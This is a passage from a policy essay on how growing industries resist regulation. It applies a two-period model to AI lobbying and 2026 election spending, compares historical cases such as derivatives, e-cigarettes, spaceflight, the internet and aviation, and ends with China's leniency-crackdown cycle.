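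### What would reveal q and r

The best evidence on q would come from cases in which a danger became known and somebody proposed a rule against it. If legislatures passed such rules less often when the industry was large, q would be growing as Callander expects. Counting defeated bills would be misleading, because bills fail for many reasons and frightened lawmakers may never introduce one. Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, accuses the industry's largest campaign network of trying to create that fear, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

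The US Senate rejected a broad proposal to preempt state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) recalls, although large technology firms increasingly lobby for federal standards that would displace those laws. The defeat reveals little about the industry's power to block safety laws, because passing preemption requires a majority, while blocking a safety law in the Senate usually takes only 41 votes.

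Evidence on r would come from rules that stayed in force after the reasons for them had gone, and especially from who benefited from those rules. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. The established airlines gained from that policy and had little reason to ask for it to end. Congress did not deregulate the industry until 1978.

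AI rules have so far been easier to loosen. The United States dropped the Diffusion Rule within months, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems before they began to apply. Neither government had found the technology safe, so these cases do not measure r directly. They do suggest that rules the industry dislikes seldom survive by inertia alone. Rules are most likely to outlive their purpose when the largest developers come to find them useful.

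### Lobbying and campaign money

Money is the easiest of Callander's four sources of power to measure. Anthropic spent at least $50,000 lobbying the US government in the third quarter of 2023, its first year of doing so, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the same quarter of 2026, it spent $2.11 million, the chipmaker Nvidia spent $2.15 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, according to company filings cited in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures total $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated $7.5 million for the quarter. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting under a definition in tax law and the other two under the lobbying law. By the watchdog's count, the three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026.

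These sums are growing fast but are not exceptional in Washington. Meta, which lobbies on many issues besides AI, spent $7.1 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Government found that clients together paid lobbyists almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record.

Spending totals do not show what a company asked for. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told the *Financial Times* that the industry wanted government support as much as it wanted to deter regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies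 Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry as a precedent for gaining power through campaign money. He says it used the huge market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. Much of the money went through Fairshake, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake attacked the industry's opponents and supported friendly candidates in both parties. In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a law the industry had sought on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. This sequence fits both Callander's and Stigler's accounts, but it does not prove that campaign money won the votes in Congress.

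*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes how AI investors and executives copied Fairshake's strategy. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of committees that favours a single, light national framework for AI. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter oversight. One of its committees raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026).

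NDTV Profit gives both networks' results in the elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won control of Congress.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected, with two of Leading the Future's races not yet called | 41 | 10 |

The success rates are misleading because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, and most of those it backed in competitive races lost. The winning candidates Public First backed included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, architects of state AI laws in California and Colorado.

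The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him. Bores still lost, 35 per cent to 39, so the race is poor evidence that money decides elections. Other legislators may still have concluded that writing an AI law attracts well-funded opposition. The contest also provoked protests from OpenAI employees, after which Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million.

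Even a winning candidate may not do what a donor wants. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. The crypto precedent also looks less impressive than it did in 2024. The crypto industry spent $166 million in the 2026 campaign, including $64 million against Sherrod Brown in Ohio, who still won his Senate race, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

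Public hostility therefore limits what the industry can buy, at least while voters pay attention. But influencing a bill's details, or whether it reaches a vote, takes much less public support than winning an election.

### When the economy does the lobbying

A government may hold back even if no company asks it to. Officials want growth, tax revenue and jobs, and many voters own shares. If officials believe a rule would slow the industry these depend on, they have a reason to avoid it.

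In the United States that belief rests partly on doubtful figures. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports that economists have put AI spending's share of American growth in 2025 at 92 per cent, 39 per cent and "basically zero". They disagree mainly about imports. Gross domestic product counts only what a country produces, but about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre goes on computer equipment, much of it made in Asia. Hannah Rubinton of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, who co-wrote the analysis behind the 39 per cent figure, thinks it is probably a maximum. The analyst Joseph Politano, who subtracts imports, attributes about 0.2 of the year's 2.2 percentage points of growth, roughly a tenth, to AI.

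The investment is large. Five American technology companies were expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other major projects. Annual capital spending on AI-related goods and services has risen by about 1.2 per cent of GDP since early 2020, compared with about 1.5 per cent in the internet boom of the 1990s, according to Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth*. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent, according to the first official estimate, reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

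The US government later raised its estimate of third-quarter economic growth from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent. Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites one analyst firm's calculation that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth. This does not mean that AI shrank the economy, because the accounts subtract imported servers that the investment figures already include, and the two entries largely cancel out.

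Rising share prices add to the effect. The National Memo commentary *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that richer households are spending their stock market gains while real wages barely grow. If so, a fall in AI shares would reduce consumer spending as well as investment, giving governments more reason to fear rules that might alarm investors.

The Spokesman-Review reports that President Trump and his advisers treated the high estimates as proof of an economic renaissance that regulation must not impede. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (December 2026) describes Trump as resisting anything that could hinder an industry he sees as driving the stock market. Neither report shows that the figures caused the policy, and an administration that already opposed regulation would also have found them convenient.

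If AI really does drive growth, a rule that slows it costs more, and a government should take that cost into account, so this kind of dependence is not capture. The government errs when it overestimates the cost. In the two-period example, it should regulate at once if the expected harm in period one is 12 and the rule costs 10, but it will wait if it wrongly believes the rule costs 15.

### When developers ask for rules

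Callander describes a race between the industry and policymakers, but some large developers have supported binding rules. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it later funded Public First. Public First's $63 million contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, whom Infobae quotes as saying that all the money is on the side of no regulation.

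Companies may ask for rules because they are worried about the technology. They may also want one national law in place of many state laws. A national law that sets weak duties and overrides stronger state laws would leave the industry with less oversight, even though it is binding. Leading the Future's support for a national framework fits the second motive. Public First's support fits it less closely, because groups that favour stronger safeguards also want states to keep broad powers.

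The wish for a national law also complicates Callander's view of time, because delay in Congress may not always favour the industry. According to Broadband Breakfast, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said at a panel in May 2026 that preemption becomes harder the longer Congress waits, because the states' laws differ.

Developers may also want rules that burden smaller rivals. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose views Conversable Economist (2022) summarises, argues that even rules with real benefits for health or safety can weaken competition. Large drug companies can more easily afford the trials that American law requires, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. The R Street Institute, a think tank, applies an old theory about Baptists and bootleggers to AI. Baptists campaigned for bans on alcohol sales out of conviction, and bootleggers quietly profited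 from the bans. Sincere safety advocates could similarly help large developers obtain rules that keep others out.

The content of a rule offers some evidence of motive. A company that wants to exclude rivals should favour licences and fixed costs that fall on everyone, and should oppose exemptions for small firms. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large developers, so the law is poorly suited to excluding start-ups, but it could still hurt a mid-sized rival about to cross the threshold. Stigler also found that politics can favour small firms. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent.

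Developers' motives affect q less than whether they disagree with each other, because a rule that one large developer supports and another opposes is easier to pass than one that the whole industry resists.

### Callander's remedies

Callander first proposes putting AI under an independent agency. Congress would keep authority over the agency, but opponents would need a large majority to change its powers by law. He would prefer a new agency devoted to AI, since an existing one may already be close to the companies. A simpler alternative is to give one existing agency clear authority in advance, so that companies cannot look for the friendliest among several. Congress would also have to decide whether lawyers, economists or engineers should run the agency.

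In the two-period example, this remedy reduces q. If an agency with standing powers cut q from one half to one tenth, the cost of waiting would fall from 13 to 10.6, which is again below the cost of regulating at once. That favours creating the authority early, even if the government postpones limits on the technology.

Stigler was sceptical of such reforms because he thought a commission serves whoever supports it politically, and that the only way to change the commission is to change that support. Independence in law gives little protection against a president who controls appointments and regards the industry as essential to growth. Callander's model agency is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and he asks how different finance would look if it had existed before the abuses of the 2000s. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom President Trump had appointed, ordered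 its staff to stop most of their work, which did not require a vote in Congress.

An agency might also become too restrictive. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* argues that politicians would eventually misuse any regulator with power over AI models, and that the regulator would almost certainly block or hinder many beneficial uses. In the example, that would raise r, so it would be sensible to combine a permanent agency with expiry dates for individual rules.

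A regulator could also try to learn about AI's dangers before the industry grows. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a government that either releases a system immediately or runs a limited trial and uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. A trial would give policymakers a head start in Callander's race, but only for dangers that it can reveal.

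Callander's second proposal is to shape the industry so that market power does not easily become political power. A government could keep the companies with the most money separate from those with the most workers and the most popular products. It could do this partly by choosing whether to regulate the underlying models or the applications built on them.

Separate companies can still combine their money. Leading the Future's backers include an investment firm, the president of a model developer, an AI search company and a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Personal fortunes matter too. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million in the 2026 campaign, and Brockman and his wife $50 million. A direct cap on such spending would face a constitutional obstacle, because since 2010 the US Supreme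 Court has treated limits on independent election spending as a breach of free speech. A forced separation is meant to reduce the industry's power, but the industry would use that power to resist it.

In Callander's best case, competing companies also oppose each other in politics and reveal what they know about the technology as they lobby. The contest between Leading the Future and Public First shows that such a division can arise without government help. It is less certain to produce reliable information, because Callander and Li found that competition can make companies' advice harder to trust. Both networks also promote AI, so their rivalry would probably be less useful to a regulator proposing a rule that would hurt every developer, such as a pause in frontier development.

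## What happened in earlier industries that were left to grow

Callander's theory predicts that rules are hardest to pass while an industry is booming. Finance has the longest record to test this against, because governments have been loosening and tightening its rules for three hundred years.

### Ten financial crises

*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, compares ten financial booms that ended in a crash. The cases are the South Sea Bubble of 1720, the English crisis of 1825, the Great Depression, the crises in Japan, Sweden and South Korea in the 1990s, the dot-com crash of 2000, and the bubbles of the 2000s in Ireland, Spain and the United States. Dagher started with Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber's list of the ten greatest bubbles, added the 1825 crisis, and split the bubbles of the 2000s into separate cases by country. He dropped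 the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s because it did little economic damage, a French bubble because it closely resembled the South Sea Bubble, and a sovereign debt crisis because it fell outside his subject.

For each episode, Dagher used the existing literature to judge whether the government had loosened or tightened its laws, supervision and enforcement. He found that governments loosened them before almost every crash, usually more intensely in the five years before it, and tightened them afterwards. In Ireland, for example, the regulator had the power to require bank directors to certify that their banks obeyed the rules. The industry objected, and the regulator never used the power. By 2006 almost a third of new Irish mortgages covered the full price of the home.

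Most of these governments advocated free markets but also subsidised credit. The US Congress required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, to devote a minimum share of their purchases to affordable housing. That share rose from 30 per cent in 1992 to 55 per cent in 2007. In these booms, governments therefore often held back on regulation as part of a wider policy of promoting the industry.

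Sweden fits the pattern least. It removed old restrictions on its banks, but supervision did not weaken and corruption stayed low. It still had a crisis, which Dagher attributes largely to economic imbalances and an unsustainable exchange rate.

Regulation is hard to measure, as Dagher concedes. The budget of the US Securities and Exchange Commission stopped growing during the dot-com boom and rose sharply after the crash, which fits his account. But staff spending at Ireland's central bank rose throughout the boom, even though ministers were openly promising light supervision. His judgements therefore rest mainly on histories written after the crashes, and hindsight may have made earlier decisions look laxer than they were.

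The larger problem is that the sample includes only booms that ended in a crash. Suppose governments loosened the rules in 90 of 100 booms, and nine of those 90 ended in a crash, as did one of the other ten. A historian who studied only the ten crashes would find that loosening came before nine of them, even though the risk of a crash was one in ten with or without loosening. The sample also cannot show how often governments loosen rules in a boom, because it leaves out any boom that a cautious regulator cooled before it could crash.

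The ten cases show that the same sequence has occurred under very different political systems. Lobbying need not be the main cause. Dagher suggests that voters, bankers and politicians may grow more optimistic together, so that even an honest politician sees less reason for costly rules. In the two-period example, a lower probability of danger favours waiting. Surveys are consistent with Dagher's explanation, since Americans' confidence in banks peaked near the height of both the dot-com boom and the housing boom.

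Elections may make the swings larger. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) presents a formal model in which competent politicians may take risks with regulation to prove their competence to voters. The resulting policy is too lax in good times and too strict in bad ones, even given what people knew at the time.

### How rules fade after a crisis

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), Columbia law professor John Coffee describes a cycle in the regulation that follows a financial crash, which he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". The financial industry usually prevails over scattered investors, as Olson would expect. But a crisis gives ambitious politicians a reason to organise the public, and a law passes. Then attention moves elsewhere, agencies write the detailed rules slowly, enforcement weakens, and eventually the legislature cuts the law back.

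The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the financial crisis, called for 390 detailed rules. By the end of 2015, agencies had completed 267 and had not even proposed 83, according to figures Dagher cites. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, points out that regulators drafted limits on bankers' bonuses but never adopted them. The banking and securities laws of the 1930s survived largely intact for half a century, while Dodd-Frank stayed that way for a few years at most. He suggests that the crash of 1929 gave the public clearer villains, and that rules against systemic risk tend to restrict easy credit, which almost everyone likes.

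Some of this retreat was reasonable. Critics argue that laws passed after a crash are defective because they are written in haste, and Coffee accepts that this can happen. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a wave of accounting scandals, led to audits that cost small companies too much, and regulators and Congress soon relaxed the requirements. Dodd-Frank imposed its strictest supervision on banks with assets of $50 billion or more. Coffee thinks that threshold was probably too low, and that the $250 billion Congress later chose may be too high. The weakening of a rule therefore does not prove that the industry captured regulators or Congress.

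Coffee's oldest example also needs correcting. Dagher shows that Parliament passed Britain's Bubble Act, which restricted the formation of companies, in June 1720, before the South Sea crash. Coffee presents the act as Parliament's angry response to that crash. Dagher also shows that the South Sea Company urged Parliament to pass it, to stop rivals from competing for investors' money. The century of enforcement that followed and the act's repeal in June 1825, at the height of the next boom, fit the cycle better.

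Coffee found no similar retreat in Europe by 2018. He thought the EU was slow both to reform and to retreat because no single party or election controls it. The EU has since postponed its AI duties, which shows that it can also retreat quickly.

### Focusing events

Coffee's cycle begins with what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue to the top of the political agenda. John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later defined it precisely enough to measure. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives Birkland's definition as an event that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. The harm is concentrated in a particular place or group.

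Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to a new oil pollution law within a year and a half. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event is usually not enough to change policy, which changes as experience accumulates. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland also writes that organised groups compete to enlarge or contain an issue after an event.

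Slow harms rarely produce such events. Governments learn of these harms from statistics, which attract less attention than a disaster. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even the COVID-19 pandemic did not fit the definition, because it spread over months, was not confined to one place and did not surprise experts. An industry that causes harm gradually may therefore avoid regulation for longer than one that causes smaller but more dramatic harm.

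### Over-the-counter derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's ability to repay. Traders buy and sell some derivatives on exchanges and arrange others privately, or "over the counter". In 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees the futures exchanges, asked whether the private market needed more regulation. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission opposed the inquiry.

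In October 1998, Congress barred the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) from regulating the private derivatives market for about six months. Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC at the time and resigned in 1999, recalls in *Deregulation* (Born, 2011) that Long-Term Capital Management had nearly failed only weeks earlier. The hedge fund had less than $5 billion of capital and $1.25 trillion in derivatives. In December 2000, the Commodity Futures Modernization Act removed the private market from the CFTC's jurisdiction and preempted state gambling laws that might have applied to it.

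In November 1999 the heads of the Treasury and the three agencies unanimously recommended changes, officially to create legal certainty and reduce systemic risk, according to the Treasury Department's *President's Working Group on Financial Markets Releases Over-the-Counter Derivatives Report*. The legal problem was real because a court might have ruled that private contracts were illegal futures and cancelled them, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* explains.

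But growth was also a stated reason. Companies argued that the old law hindered innovation and exposed them to foreign competitors. Opponents of Born's inquiry had warned that regulation could drive an $80 trillion business overseas, according to American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone*. Born's successor, William Rainer, told senators that legal uncertainty was affecting the country's position in the market (Rainer, 2000, *Testimony Before the Senate Agriculture Committee*). The case therefore meets all three parts of the test for regulatory restraint.

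The over-the-counter derivatives market grew more than sevenfold in seven and a half years, to $672.6 trillion in June 2008. That figure is the notional amount, which the parties use to calculate their payments, and is far larger than what they could lose. Losses were still very large. The insurer American International Group (AIG) had sold $79 billion of protection against defaults on risky mortgage securities without setting money aside to pay claims, and the US government eventually committed more than $180 billion to rescue it. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires dealers to settle many derivatives through clearing houses, trade them on exchanges or similar platforms, and report them to regulators.

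The law of 2000's role in causing the crisis is disputed. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called it a key turning point, but Born was one of the ten commissioners, and the four Republican appointees dissented. The Wall Street Journal opinion article *After Five Years, Dodd-Frank Is a Failure* (2015) cites a count showing that restrictions on financial services grew every year from 1999 to 2008, but this is weak evidence about a market that Congress had exempted. Ireland is a better reason to doubt the law's role, because it had one of the worst crises with ordinary mortgages and few complex instruments. Derivatives probably spread and enlarged the American losses, but careless lending would have done serious damage without them.

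The case supports Callander's claim that a growing industry can block rules. A member of the U.S. Congress recalled after the crisis that colleagues had heavily defeated two amendments to regulate derivatives while the economy was booming. The claim needs one qualification, because Congress did regulate the market in 2010, when it was far larger. By then the crisis had reduced the industry's power to block a rule (q in the two-period example). A government that relies on such a reduction can regulate only after the harm has occurred.

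### E-cigarettes

In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes and let it extend that authority to other tobacco products. The agency was already trying to regulate e-cigarettes as drug-delivery devices, but a federal appeals court rejected this approach in 2010. The FDA did not bring e-cigarettes under its tobacco rules until 2016. That delay fits Wansley's account of agencies that wait for evidence.

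From August 2016, a company needed the FDA's authorisation to launch a new e-cigarette. Products already on sale could stay on the market while their makers prepared applications, which were due by August 2018. In 2017 the agency postponed that deadline to August 2022. Wansley's explanation does not cover this second delay, because the rule already existed.

The FDA said it wanted to encourage new products that might be less dangerous than cigarettes. Its motive was partly growth but mainly health, and the health motive had some basis. Clinical trials have since found that nicotine e-cigarettes help more smokers quit than patches or gum do.

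Juul, a small e-cigarette with high-nicotine cartridges, soon dominated the market. Its maker sold 2.2 million devices in 2016 and 16.2 million in 2017, according to researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The government's National Youth Tobacco Survey recorded the share of high school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days.

| Year | High school students using e-cigarettes |
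|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% |
| 2017 | 11.7% |
| 2018 | 20.8% |
| 2019 | 27.5% |
| 2020 | 19.6% |
| 2024 | 7.8% |

The 2017 postponement probably explains less of this rise than its timing suggests. Under the original schedule, companies that applied on time could have kept selling until August 2019 while the FDA reviewed their products, so Juul could have been on sale legally during the 2018 and 2019 student surveys. The slow start to regulation did more damage, because Juul reached the shops in 2015, when it needed no authorisation. If it had arrived after August 2016, its maker would have had to apply first.

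The delay ended in court after paediatricians and health groups sued. In 2019 a federal judge in Maryland ruled that the FDA had exceeded its authority by suspending the review the law required. He set a new deadline, which eventually fell in September 2020. Companies applied to sell more than six million products, and the agency rejected the great majority. Youth use has since fallen, although the pandemic, changes in the survey and a new national minimum age of 21 make it hard to say how much the review contributed.

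In 2019 and early 2020, more than 2,800 Americans went to hospital with lung injuries after vaping, and 68 died. Investigators traced most cases to an additive in illicit cannabis cartridges rather than to the nicotine vaping industry's own products. The deaths still increased pressure for action against flavoured nicotine, and in January 2020 the FDA announced that it would act against most flavoured cartridges.

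### Commercial human spaceflight

The American ban on safety rules for space passengers was due to end in December 2012. Congress extended it to 2015, then to 2023, then several times by a few months, and in 2024 to January 2028. Supporters argued each time that the industry was too young and regulators had too little experience with it to write good rules.

This argument assumed that the industry would produce the experience, but for a long time it produced much less than Congress expected when it chose eight years. No American company flew a paying passenger on its own spacecraft until 2021, nine years after the original ban was due to end. By early 2024, companies had flown fewer than 100 private passengers.

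The space industry, whose success ICLE attributes partly to the ban, mostly launches satellites, which passenger rules would not cover. SpaceX's Dragon capsule, which carries private customers into orbit, also passed a separate NASA safety certification because NASA astronauts use it. The ban mainly affected short tourist flights by companies such as Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic.

In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart on a test flight with no passengers on board, killing the co-pilot, a professional test pilot. Investigators found that he had unlocked part of the tail too early and that the builder had not protected the craft against such a mistake. The law allowed the Federal Aviation Administration to restrict design features that had caused a death, but the agency issued no passenger-safety rule. A year later Congress extended the ban on such rules by eight years.

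No paying passenger had died on an American commercial spaceflight when Congress renewed the ban in 2024. That is encouraging, but there had been too few flights to show that the vehicles are safe. If each flight had a one in 50 chance of a fatal accident, there would still be about a two in three chance of completing 20 flights without one.

### The internet in the 1990s

Defenders of light regulation often cite the early internet. In *Pursuing light-touch regulation of emerging industries*, an essay for the George W. Bush Institute, Clark lists internet services among the industries that such policies helped the United States dominate. Clark also cites a McKinsey estimate that young, fast-growing companies and other "standout firms" accounted for almost four-fifths of America's recent lead over Europe in productivity growth.

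The US government held back from restricting the internet in several ways, and each time its stated reason was growth. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post. In a 1997 policy paper, the White House urged governments to let private companies lead and to avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce. In 1998 Congress barred new taxes on internet access for three years, a ban it later made permanent.

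The US government regulated some parts of the internet in the 1990s. Congress passed a law protecting the online privacy of children under 13, and the government restricted exports of strong encryption for most of the decade. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, asked Congress for a general law on online privacy, but Congress never passed one.

About one American adult in seven used the internet in 1995, and about half did by 2000. American companies went on to lead the world in search, online shopping and social media. But the United States also had public research funding, abundant venture capital and a large market with one language. Some of Europe's rules were light too. An EU law of 2000 protected websites from liability for users' posts, provided they removed illegal material once they knew of it. Light regulation probably helped American companies,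 but the comparison cannot show how much.

The federal government has never ended this restraint. Congress has narrowed Section 230 only slightly, while states such as California have passed their own privacy laws. Harms such as the loss of privacy accumulated gradually, and no single disaster forced Congress to act. Whether the policy succeeded depends on how one weighs these harms against the benefits, and Clark's essay covers mainly the benefits.

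### Civil aviation, where the industry asked for rules

Early American aviation had no federal safety rules. After the First World War, anyone could buy a surplus military aircraft and sell rides in it without a licence or an inspection. Crashes frightened customers, and insurers and investors were wary of the business. Aircraft makers and operators therefore wanted the federal government to set standards. After several failed bills, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926, which required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents.

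American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 173,000 in 1929. The new safety rules were not the only reason for this growth. The government was also paying airlines to carry mail, and Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927 made flying fashionable. But the growth shows that the rules did not stifle the industry.

The aviation companies wanted rules because passengers could not judge which aircraft were safe. When one careless operator had a crash, every other operator lost business. Federal certification helped careful companies attract customers and required careless ones to meet the same standards.

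Accidents kept aviation oversight on the political agenda. A crash that killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935 added to the pressure for the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938. A 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people and led to the 1958 law that created the Federal Aviation Agency. Congress kept the safety rules when it deregulated the airlines in 1978.

### Why aviation was different

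| Industry | Who held back, and how | Stated reason | Growth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | Congress, by a short ban on new rules and then a statutory exemption | Legal certainty, innovation, foreign competition | More than sevenfold from 2000 to 2008 | Financial crisis, then Dodd-Frank |
| E-cigarettes | The FDA, by postponing its review | Products less harmful than cigarettes | Juul sales up sevenfold in a year | Surge in youth use, then a court order |
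| Spaceflight | Congress, by a ban it has repeatedly extended | A young industry with little flight experience | No paying passengers until 2021 | Ban in force until 2028 |
| Internet | Congress and the White House, by legal protection, a tax ban and inaction on privacy | Growth led by private companies | Adults online up from about 14% to about half, 1995 to 2000 | Most federal restraint still in place |
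| Civil aviation | Congress, by failing to pass bills before 1926 | No single stated reason | Passengers up from 6,000 to 173,000, 1926 to 1929 | Lasting safety rules at the industry's request |

The gains from all five industries were easy to see or, as with space tourism, at least to imagine. They help explain why politicians wanted these industries to succeed, but not why aviation got rules so early.

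The lack of an agency in charge explains only some of these cases. It mattered for derivatives, where the CFTC's authority was in doubt, and for e-cigarettes before 2016. Aviation also had no federal regulator in 1926, but Congress gave the task to the Commerce Department. Spaceflight has had a regulator throughout. Born notes that the Federal Reserve had the power to stop abusive mortgage lending nationwide but did not use that power effectively, despite repeated warnings.

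The industries differ most clearly in who suffered the harm and when. Air crashes were immediate and public, and they reduced the industry's sales. The harm from derivatives took years to appear and fell largely on taxpayers and on people who had never bought one. Nicotine addiction develops slowly and brings customers back. People who lose privacy online usually notice no harm at the time, and their data earn the company money. In the last three industries, the harm did not reduce sales until much later, if at all, so companies had little commercial reason to ask for rules.

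Spaceflight doesn't fit this explanation well, because companies have supported the ban even though a fatal tourist flight would be as visible as any air crash and would frighten customers away. They may believe that their own precautions are enough, or that rules written so early would lock in the wrong designs. Their few customers are also wealthy people who have accepted the danger in writing and may tolerate risks that airline passengers would not.

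Aviation is only one case, so it can suggest this explanation but not prove it. A stronger test would compare many industries where accidents hurt sales with many where they did not.

### Industries that nobody investigates

Historical examples of regulatory restraint are a biased sample, because disasters are far better documented than uneventful growth. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses and read millions of pages of documents, but governments don't set up commissions to study why an unregulated industry did no harm. Most products that regulators considered and left alone never had a crisis, and few people remember that anyone proposed a rule. A list of famous cases therefore makes restraint look more dangerous than it usually is.

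Advocates of restraint choose their cases too. Clark's list of industries that flourished under light regulation includes semiconductors, computers, biotechnology and shale gas, but not derivatives or e-cigarettes. Some of his examples also faced stricter rules than he suggests. He counts aviation among the industries that the government left to private enterprise in the 1920s, although federal safety rules began in 1926. He praises Congress for leaving television to the market, but the Federal Communications Commission issued no permits for new stations from 1948 to 1952 while it reorganised the frequencies.

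Both lists omit products that never reached the market because rules came too early. These products had no customers, so historians can rarely study what was lost. FM radio is an exception because the technology survived its restrictions and people later saw what they had missed.

A fairer study would choose industries before knowing how they turned out. It could take every American industry whose sales grew tenfold within a decade, record whether the government held back, and follow each one for thirty years. The sample would include nuclear power, which the government controlled closely from the start, as well as Chinese-style internet platforms, software and many industries that never made the news. The researchers would have to count benefits and harms on the same scale and judge how strict the rules were without knowing the outcome. Even then, governments probably regulate the most dangerous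 industries first, so the lightly regulated ones could look safe because they were safe to begin with.

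## China's cycle of leniency and crackdown, and its AI rules

Callander expects a growing industry to gain the power to block rules. Chinese companies have much less of that power, because the Communist Party controls the legislature, the regulators and the courts and can act against any company within days. Yet China also left its internet companies largely alone for about a decade, then cracked down on them in late 2020.

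Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, attributes both the leniency and the crackdown to how the Chinese state works. She explains her model in the book *High Wire* (2024) and applies it to AI in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024).

### Why officials do too little and then too much

Chinese officials' careers depend on their superiors, so regulators look for signals of what the top leadership wants. While the leaders want growth, agencies do little, because strict enforcement risks contradicting them. When the leaders signal a crackdown, agencies overreach as they compete to show loyalty and expand their jurisdiction. Courts and legislators rarely restrain them in either phase. The crackdown frightens investors, the leaders signal support for business again, and the agencies ease off.

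Companies help prolong the lenient phase. Zhang told The Wire China that Pony Ma, the founder of Tencent, has submitted more than 50 proposals to the national legislature and was the first to suggest Internet Plus, the government's 2015 programme for bringing digital technology into older industries. State-owned funds and members of politically powerful families also invest in technology companies. The first draft of China's e-commerce law, released in 2017, had eight provisions protecting customers' data, but most disappeared after the companies lobbied against them.

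Local governments need tax revenue and jobs, so a city has little reason to be the first to restrict a large employer. The same incentive applies to AI. In May 2023 Beijing had 38 of 70 Chinese large language models, and became the first provincial-level government to adopt a policy promoting generative AI. Shanghai and Shenzhen passed AI regulations in 2022 that call for stricter treatment of high-risk uses, but neither explains how to classify them.

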